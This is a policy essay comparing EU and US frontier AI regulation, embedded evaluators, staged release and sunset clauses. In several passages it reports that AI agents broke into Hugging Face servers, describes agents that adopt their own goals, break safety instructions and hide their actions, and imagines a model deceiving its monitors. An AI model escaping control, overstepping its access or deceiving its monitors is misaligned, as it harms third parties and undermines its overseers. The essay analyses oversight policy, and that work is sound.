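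This was a measured response. Asking questions takes little effort and produces evidence for any stronger step. But four months after gaining its powers, the Office had not opened a formal investigation, and a long investigation could end with findings about a model no longer in use.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has no enforcement powers, published its assessment of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better sandboxes would address the security lapses but might not solve the training problem.

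### Does the Act cover a model that nobody has released?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Office can punish either company. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason. OpenAI has said that an internal research model it never released was mainly responsible. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, which does not fit an escape well.

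On the other side, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to secure it and report serious incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The case against OpenAI therefore looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released, than for the unreleased model, although Sol apparently played the smaller part. If this reading is right, the Act applies least clearly to the models most likely to surprise their developers. A company could keep its most dangerous model unreleased for months, and the Office might have no right to be told if the model escaped.

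The exemption has a sensible purpose. Developers need to test dangerous abilities before release, and fining them for every bad result would encourage them to test less. But harm to people outside the company is more serious than a bad test result. Arnold and Llerena propose reporting rules that cover unreleased models and surprising events even when nobody has been hurt. To avoid discouraging tests, they would set minimum requirements for risk assessments and let companies combine and anonymize some reports. The EU could adopt similar rules without requiring companies to get approval for every experiment.

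### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The AI Act's other rules have been more exposed to politics. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In September Virkkunen said she opposed any delay, according to *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Two months later the Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The AI part became law on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the final dates.

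| Rule | Original date | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Watermarks from AI generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI "nudification" and child abuse imagery | None | December 2026 |
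| Enforcement of duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay does not by itself prove that industry got its way, because many of the technical standards companies needed to comply were unfinished, and the Omnibus left the systemic-risk duties alone. It also gave the AI Office authority over more systems, including some that developers build on their own general-purpose models. Still, the episode shows that the Office cannot protect the rules it enforces. Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk rules, and they could postpone the duties for frontier models too.

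### Who can put pressure on the Office?

Member states have limited direct control over the Office. Their Board advises the Office and is told about alerts, but it cannot veto an investigation. Commissioners may not take instructions from national governments. Governments have more influence over the law, as the Omnibus showed, and over who becomes a commissioner.

The Commission is a more immediate source of pressure. Both it and the AI Office promote European AI as well as regulating it. Japan's nuclear regulator was in a similar position inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The AI Office's conflict is milder because most of the companies under scrutiny are American, and a strict decision against them would not directly obstruct a European industrial plan. The Office might find it harder to be strict with Mistral, a French company. It also has to consider how the US government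 would react to a large fine on an American company.

Public alarm has not yet pushed the Office into a drastic step. The incidents were widely reported in July, but the Office began by asking questions, and its procedures require reasons before it can restrict a model. The Commission's leaders are more sensitive to the political mood. The Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act in November 2025, and in September 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced talks with AI companies on how public authorities could help them pace frontier development (Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). Because the Office is part of the Commission, it could come under pressure to be lenient one year and severe the next.

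A separate agency with its own budget and a head on a long fixed term would be better protected. But it would take years to create, and the history of derivatives shows that independent agencies can still fail to notice risks. Requiring the Office to publish its reasons for closing an alert, with trade secrets removed, would be a quicker improvement. Outsiders could then see whether it had ignored the panel for political reasons.

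### Warning about harm that has not happened

Legally, the panel can alert the Office to a risk that has never hurt anyone. An alert requires a reason to suspect danger, which laboratory tests could provide. The Office can respond by asking questions, carrying out an evaluation or imposing a restriction, so it has the milder options that Japan's disaster council lacked.

An alert from the panel must concern a particular model and name its developer, so alerts are poorly suited to dangers that arise from interactions among many companies' agents, or from a training method that all the companies use. The panel can suggest such topics for future work, but the two-week deadline for alerts would not apply. The research exemption may also leave the Office without authority to act on a dangerous model that is still in the laboratory.

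The majority requirement is another obstacle. Suppose 25 of the 60 members think there is a 10% chance that a model could escape its developer's control, and the other 35 think there is no chance. The average estimate is about 4%, which would easily justify asking the company some questions, but the alert would fail. Requiring a majority makes sense for an alert that leads to a recall, and frequent alerts might lose their force, as the IMF's staff feared their own warnings would. But the rule is too strict when the likely result is a letter. A third of the members can already ask for company documents, and the EU could let the same number require the Office to give a written answer.

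A member who lost the vote would have few other ways to raise the alarm. Panel members have less freedom to publish than Born did, because they sign a confidentiality agreement and the Commission can dismiss them for breaking it. Any three members can ask for a public hearing, though the chair may refuse. They could discuss published research there, but they would have to leave out evidence from a company's own files, even if it was the most worrying.

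## Proposals of 2026 for a US frontier AI regulator

The United States has no equivalent of the European AI Office, but by early December 2026 members of Congress had made three proposals to create one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require outside evaluation of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by then.

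| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main power to block | Temporary emergency order | No release without approval | Refusal of release, emergency order |
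| Timeline | Introduced in July, revised summary on 19 November | Introduced on 3 December | Outline on 19 November, draft text on 2 December |

### FRONTIER: private verifiers and emergency orders

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan and four other members. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee session in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally supported Trahan's November revision, which, unlike the July version, would not override stronger state laws.

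Under the July version, the Commerce Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under secretaries usually need the Senate's approval, so this would remove a check on the appointment. An official who appoints an officer can normally dismiss them too, so the Under Secretary could lose the job for displeasing the Secretary.

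The Under Secretary would license private verifiers. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control.

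Verifiers would apply a kind of cost-benefit test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to reduce the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. If a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and has a 0.4% yearly chance of killing a million Americans, the expected loss at $10 million a life is $40 billion a year, so the model passes. If the chance is 0.6%, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails, but no verifier could tell those two probabilities apart.

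Another weakness of the test is that a developer would not have to buy a $10 million safeguard that would halve the danger if the model passes without it. An ordinary regulatory analysis compares alternatives and would support requiring the safeguard. Congress could fix this by also requiring any safeguard whose own benefits exceed its cost.

The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding but would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, after which the developer could challenge it in court. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, a provision that the swine flu programme of 1976 lacked.

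Developers would have to report several kinds of incident well before they were serious enough to justify such an order. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident need not involve any harm, but that the government could act only on large events. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as a loss of control, which developers would have to report. But breaking into 41 servers is far less serious than causing 50 deaths, so the Secretary would have needed other evidence to order a halt.

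The July rules cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The Under Secretary could raise that figure but not lower it, so if better methods made a dangerous model possible with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold without new legislation.

### MONITOR and SAFE: licences and government testers

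Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Requiring approval puts the burden of proof on the company, as drug law did with thalidomide. But this requirement alone would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

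The SAFE AI Act would go further, placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing AI testing office, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

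*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents an outline on which the sponsors were still seeking comments. They promise due process and limit the Secretary's emergency power to cases of "serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

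Under any of the three bills, OIRA would still review the Commerce Department's major rules unless Congress exempted them. The cost-benefit duty applies to general rules, so a federal testing standard would go through months of economic analysis. An order halting a company's best model would not, because the duty doesn't cover decisions about a single model. Sparing emergency orders this delay makes sense, but the Secretary could publish a break-even figure soon after issuing an order, before deciding whether to renew the order.

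### What the courts and the White House have left of independence

Congress has traditionally insulated regulators by forbidding the president to dismiss them without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for multi-member commissions in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), but struck it down for the single head of a powerful agency in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020).

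In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without alleging any fault. That September, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while it considered whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that let Congress protect commissioners from dismissal without cause. At the December hearing, most justices seemed inclined to side with the president. The Court had suggested earlier in 2025 that the Federal Reserve might be an exception because of its unusual structure and history, but that reasoning would hardly apply to a new AI commission. Congress would therefore be unwise to design one that depends on protecting its members from dismissal.

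None of this makes much difference to the three bills, because their sponsors have chosen a regulator under political control, and the president can already dismiss the Commerce Secretary at will.

Independent commissions also used to write rules without OIRA's review. An executive order of February 2025, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, required them to submit their significant rules to OIRA and to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. It exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates but not its supervision of banks. A future president could revoke the order, but until then even an AI regulator outside the Commerce Department would have to submit its significant rules to the White House for review.

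For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to decide the meaning for themselves. If the Secretary halted a model because of an "impending" catastrophe that might be a year away, and the developer argued that the word means days, a judge would decide what it means. Judges still give weight to an agency's findings of fact, and Congress can expressly let an agency define a term. An AI law should therefore either define "impending" or say who may do so.

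Congress can still protect officials who investigate and publish from being dismissed by the president. The July FRONTIER bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, report each year on whether the verifiers are independent of the AI industry. The head of the office serves a 15-year term and can be removed by Congress but not by the president. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so the office could never block a model. But Congress could ask it to list dangers that the Commerce Department had ignored, and the Commerce Secretary could not stop it from publishing the list.

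### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outside evaluators already work inside AI companies by agreement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given access similar to an employee's to six staff of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

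OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. METR's access at Anthropic therefore looks broader, but OpenAI has let in more organisations, which makes it less likely that a problem one group misses will go unnoticed.

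METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, was an early test of Anthropic's terms. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic allowed METR to publish these conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but outsiders can't judge whether it is, and no law entitles an official to read the full version.

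Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large American banks. Both have daily access, which lets them see how a company behaves between formal tests. But examiners work for the government and can demand records, and their agencies see everything and can order a bank to change. METR cannot compel a company to do anything, though it can tell the public more than an examiner could, because examiners' reports are confidential.

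Banks with resident examiners have still got into serious trouble. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades in London while some 65 examiners from one agency were working at the bank. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from the Federal Reserve. Examiners can miss a danger even with good access, and finding one does little good unless somebody makes the company fix it.

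An embedded evaluator may also adopt the company's point of view. A fixed term and a waiting period before joining the company would help, and federal law already requires senior bank examiners to wait a year. How evaluators are chosen and paid probably matters more. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates when the real figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was really over, and the factories cut their pollution.

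Smoke is much easier to measure than the danger from an AI model, so rechecking would work less well for AI. But under the July FRONTIER bill, the company hires its own verifier, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The Under Secretary could instead assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The deadline may make these proposals urgent, because if each company chooses its own auditors, practices may form that will be hard to change by law later.

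### Sacks, Ball and the case for public authority

In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that he again called it regulatory capture when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation providing for outside testing, government power to block training and a waiting period between generations of models. On this view, companies spread alarm to get rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford. A rule that costs $20 million to follow would take up 0.2% of a $10 billion research budget but 20% of a $100 million one.

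The July FRONTIER bill largely avoids that problem, because its costliest duties apply only to the largest developers. Sacks's worry applies more strongly to the limits on growth in the SAFE AI Act. If every company could improve its models by at most 20% a year, a newcomer that started behind could never catch up. Leading companies may also influence the standards. The July bill directs developers to adopt widely accepted industry practices, and the companies that have been at the frontier longest have done the most to establish those practices.

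Anthropic's lobbying suggests a different kind of capture. A draft bill that it had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop a dangerous release. Hashim favours strict rules and was writing an opinion piece. If he is right, Anthropic wanted a light burden for itself, which a firm trying to crush its rivals with regulation would not seek. The remedy for both kinds of capture is to keep companies from writing the rules, though neither kind shows that their warnings are false.

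Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, would avoid a central regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government license private bodies to set standards and audit developers. Developers could join voluntarily, and those that earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers did with their models, unless the developers had been reckless or deceitful. The government could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations. Several private bodies could try different methods and pay for scarce experts, while a single regulator's mistake would affect the whole industry. Politicians would also find it harder to use private bodies against a company they disliked.

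Developers would prefer a lenient body, and the threat of losing its licence deters a body from leniency only if someone finds out. Suppose a private body certifies a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster. There is about an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without a disaster, so the body would probably look competent for decades. Competition between auditors works best where mistakes show up quickly and often, as they would with faulty medical advice. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills borrow Ball's private verifiers and share this weakness, even though they put the government above the verifiers.

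Supporters of public authority point out that the companies now write their own rules. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Jacobs said when she published the SAFE outline. Schiff wrote in September that he was glad the biggest companies wanted regulation (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026), but he too wanted the law to require independent monitors in every company, so that no developer could decline to have them.

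The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews an earlier federal proposal, notes that an industry of private assessors would have to start from nothing. With only about five frontier developers, government assessment might be faster and more independent, but it would need enough staff to meet its deadlines. Under the earlier proposal, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline, just as a company could sell a new drug before 1962 if the FDA did not act within 60 days.

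Government testing is the better choice for so few companies, and Ball's warning about political abuse is a reason to let private evaluators publish their own results too. If METR and the government disagreed about a model, a Secretary who wanted to favour or punish its developer would find that harder to justify.

### A false video and a hidden danger

Under the July FRONTIER bill, the Secretary could suspend an AI model on a preliminary finding, but the order would lapse after 45 days. To go further, the Secretary would need a written finding that could survive a hearing. Suppose a widely shared video seems to show an AI agent shutting down a hospital, and investigators find two months later that a technician had unplugged the wrong server. A preliminary suspension ordered right after the video would have lapsed by then. These limits are good protection against a scare, but the Secretary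 who makes the finding is also a politician who feels the public pressure.

A licensing official under the MONITOR Act could respond to the video by taking longer over the next approval. The official would not have to declare an emergency, and nobody would blame them for discoveries the model might have made. The Act should therefore set a deadline for each decision and require written reasons for a refusal. If the official misses the deadline, the company should be able to go to court for a decision but should not get permission automatically.

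If the video came out in the first 18 months under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary would have the power to halt a model but few of the standards and resident evaluators needed to judge whether a halt was justified. Congress could bring the evaluators in first, since the companies have already shown that outsiders can start work before the rules are complete.

The ranking changes if the danger is real but hidden. Suppose a developer is using an unreleased model for its own research and the model has begun to deceive its monitors, but nobody has been hurt and the public doesn't know. If the SAFE AI Act were fully in force, government staff would have tested the model before the company used it, and CAISI could require more human oversight without proving that a disaster was close. The Act is therefore the strongest of the three at acting before harm. A MONITOR official could deny the company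 a licence to release the model, but that would not stop the research.

The FRONTIER bill would fall between them. The developer would have to report the deception if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the verifier could examine the records. But the Secretary could not order a halt until the risk was present or impending, and the verifier that had to warn of the risk would be working for the developer.

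## Sunset clauses, triggers and staged release for AI

The 45-day limit on emergency orders in the July FRONTIER bill is a small sunset clause, a provision that ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. A trigger rule imposes a duty only once a stated condition holds. Staged release lets a limited group use an AI model before everyone can. All three let a government act on what it knows now and change course later, which should appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. But this flexibility helps only if officials learn more in the meantime and still have the power to act on it.

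### Paying to keep a choice open

A government can postpone building a dam, but it can't recover a canyon once it has flooded it. Suppose the dam is worth 10, and the canyon will turn out to be worth either 16 or nothing, with equal probability. The canyon is worth 8 on average, so building now looks better than preserving it. But if officials could wait a year and learn the canyon's true value, they would preserve it if it was worth 16 and build the dam if it was worth nothing, for an average value of 13. The extra 3 is the option value of waiting, and the government should accept any delay that loses less than 3 in value. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out this argument for environmental decisions in 1974.

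In 2006, Sunstein based his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on option value. He argued that when a loss would be irreversible and regulators are unsure how likely it is or when it might come, they should be willing to pay something now to keep the power to act later. Unlike the maximin rule, this principle limits how much they should pay, because the option is worth only what they can gain by using it.

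Sunstein also pointed out that precautions can be irreversible. Money spent on a needless safeguard is lost, and so is the life of a patient who dies while regulators delay an AI-designed drug. The principle therefore favours cheap and temporary precautions over restriction in general.

### A small release before a large one

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to AI. In their analysis, a developer can sell a new system to everyone at once or try it on a limited group first. The trial does harm in proportion to the number of users, but it may also reveal how harmful the system is, and a larger trial is more likely to do so. The regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or only a trial, and sets the trial's maximum size. After the trial, it either approves the system for everyone or orders its withdrawal.

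Developers sometimes run such trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 decision to give its Mythos model to a restricted group before any wider release. When the choice is left to developers, though, they will tend to run too large a trial or skip it, because they bear only a small part of the harm and may be too optimistic about the rest.

Testing an AI model before release can be better than releasing it at once or banning it. In an invented example, a new model has a 10% chance of being harmful. Releasing it brings a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 2,000 if it is harmful. Releasing it at once is therefore worth 90 − 200 = −110 on average, which is worse than a ban, worth 0. A test that costs 10 catches 80% of harmful models and never stops a safe one. Testing the model and releasing it only if it passes is worth 90 − 40 − 10 = 40 on average.

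| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Release at once | −110 |
| Ban | 0 |
| Test that catches 50% of harmful models | −20 |
| Test that catches 60% | 0 |
| Test that catches 80% | 40 |
| Test that catches 95% | 70 |

The ban is better than the test if the test catches fewer than 60% of harmful models. The required rate rises with the possible loss. If a harmful model would cause a loss of 20,000 instead of 2,000, a test would have to catch 96% of harmful models to beat a ban. Staged release therefore suits moderate dangers better than catastrophic ones, unless the tests are extremely good.

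Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, reaches a similar result by comparing the expected cost of wrongly stopping a technology with that of wrongly allowing it. The regulator should stop the technology without waiting if wrongly allowing it would cost far more, permit it without waiting if wrongly stopping it would cost far more, and otherwise wait and monitor. In the example, wrongly banning the model costs 90 on average and wrongly releasing it costs 200, so Kaivanto's rule would favour the ban if the evidence could not distinguish safe models from harmful ones at all. A trial with few users and a fixed end limits the cost of a mistake while the regulator learns.

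### Why a tax is not enough

Economists often recommend taxing a company for the harm it does to others, so that it takes the harm into account. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this works if the developer and the regulator agree about the danger, but not if the developer is more optimistic.

Suppose the developer in the example must pay for all the harm its model causes, but thinks the chance of harm is only one in 200. It expects to pay 10 on average if it releases the model untested. Testing would reduce that by 8 but cost 10, so it skips the test. An honest developer would make the same choice, since it believes the model is safe.

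A developer that accepts the 10% figure may also skip the test if it could not pay for all the damage from a disaster. If it can lose at most 100 before going bankrupt, the test again saves it 8 and costs 10. Many catastrophes would cost far more than any AI company owns.

The regulator could instead charge the tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. But to get the right amount of testing, it would have to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, which it cannot observe. Developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax. A single rate would lead optimists to run trials that were too large and pessimists to run trials that were too small. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because it applies whatever the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could work if it confiscated all the revenue from a trial of the wrong size, but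 that is close to a ban on such trials.

Their conclusion depends on judging every outcome by the regulator's estimate of the danger, so an availability cascade that frightened the regulator would make excessive caution look optimal. The case for limits over taxes is strong when developers are overconfident, but much weaker when officials have misjudged the risk.

### California's yearly review

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and must report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

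California's Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year and recommend updates, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. This follows the advice of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned around the time he vetoed SB 1047. The report recommended that lawmakers be able to change both a threshold's value and what it measures.

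SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that this threshold would have been out of date within months, when the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research, but many developers would also exclude it when reporting their own costs.

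SB 53's review is a weak remedy because the department can only recommend changes to definitions, and the legislature must pass a bill to make them. The European Commission, by contrast, can revise its own threshold. SB 53's review also covers only which developers and models fall under the law, not what counts as an incident. Losing control of a model is reportable if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify on that ground. A yearly review would be more useful if it also covered incidents from the past year that the law had missed.

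### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that a developer that trains a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, so that AI systems don't improve their successors faster than people can check them. This is staged release inside the company, and it covers internal use that is missed by rules that apply only when a model goes on sale.

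Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes today's models might be six generations away from extremely dangerous ones. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with the older model.

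In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore requires an international agreement. If he is right, a national wait of three months per model would not provide enough time to solve the problem.

A 90-day wait could still serve the more modest aim of finding out whether a particular model is dangerous, depending on what evaluators can do in that time. In the invented example, a wait that raised detection from 50% to 80% would turn a test worse than a ban into one worth 40. A wait in which nobody ran new tests would delay release without any benefit. Someone must also be able to extend the wait if the results are bad, and Amodei's plan would let the government block risky training.

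### Who decides that a trigger has gone off?

Anthropic's safety policy contains a trigger for research that AI has accelerated. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the trigger applies when Anthropic has seen, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI's contribution must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to, for example, more computing power.

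In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

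METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which was meant to give early warning. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed it by early November. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

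Anthropic deserves some credit for this trigger. It counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so it can go off before any harm occurs, and the company announced that it had gone off while preparing to sell shares to the public. But the episode also shows that a precise threshold means little when the measurement is rough. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up. An estimate that rough can't distinguish 1.97 from the threshold of 2, so Anthropic could honestly have kept reporting for some time that it was just below the threshold.

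An early-warning trigger should therefore go off when an independent evaluator finds it plausible that a developer has crossed the line. This would produce more false alarms, which is acceptable if the developer only has to run extra tests or answer questions. A trigger that halts a model should require stronger evidence, and the law could include both kinds.

Companies have an interest in leaving the details of triggers vague. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law explained in far more detail how the law would override state laws than how to measure models or define thresholds. A law with a trigger that nobody can measure would override state laws at once, but the duties meant to replace them might never take effect.

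### Do expiry dates make legislators look again?

A sunset clause should correct a false alarm like the ban on floor sealant, because politicians who would never sponsor a repeal can let the ban lapse. American experience suggests that such clauses often lead to a vote but less often to a serious review.

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. These laws abolished agencies on a fixed date unless the legislature renewed them. Common Cause, which had campaigned for the laws, counted about 1,500 reviews in a 1982 survey. Roughly one in five ended an agency, and nearly a third led to changes. But many of the abolished agencies were minor or inactive. Richard Kearney, a scholar of public administration, found that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by 1990. The reviews took up a lot of legislators'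 time and attracted heavy lobbying.

Texas kept its sunset law and gave the reviews to a permanent commission with its own staff, whose reviews have led to the abolition of about 40 agencies since 1977. Even there, the legislature ended its 2017 regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, because the renewal had become a bargaining chip in a fight over property taxes and transgender people's use of bathrooms. The governor had to call a special session to save the board. A company that wanted to weaken an AI safety agency could use the agency's expiry date as leverage in the same way.

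The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, is a closer parallel to a law made in alarm. Sixteen of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two a new expiry date. The deadline did some good, because Congress used the renewal to order audits by the Justice Department's inspector general, who reported in 2007 that the FBI had seriously misused its power to demand customer records.

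Congress renewed the remaining powers several more times before 2015, with few changes, and most members knew little about how the government was using them. By 2015, Edward Snowden had revealed that the government was using one of the powers to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and a federal appeals court had ruled that the law did not allow it. The expiry date gave Congress an occasion to end the bulk collection that June, but it did so because of the leak and the ruling. The powers lapsed in March 2020 after the two chambers failed to agree on another renewal.

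Planned reviews of regulations have a similar record. In 2010, McCray, Oye and Petersen searched American health, safety and environmental programmes and found only a handful that both gathered new evidence and revised their rules in response. One was the national limit on fine particles in the air, which the EPA must review every five years. Even this programme has often run late. The EPA set a particle standard in 1987 and did not revise it until 1997, after the American Lung Association sued.

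In 2007 the Government Accountability Office examined reviews of existing rules at nine agencies. Reviews required by law most often led to no change, while those that officials chose to do led to action more often. This suggests that a specific reason to review a rule is a better trigger than a scheduled date. It does not prove that mandatory reviews are useless, because officials naturally choose rules they already suspect need changing.

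An AI law with a sunset clause should require an independent evaluation several months before the expiry date, with access to companies' records. Congress should also choose which provisions expire. An order halting a model is costly, so it should lapse unless officials justify it again. A duty to report incidents should stay in force because it costs little, and if it lapsed during a political fight, regulators would lose the evidence they needed for the next decision.

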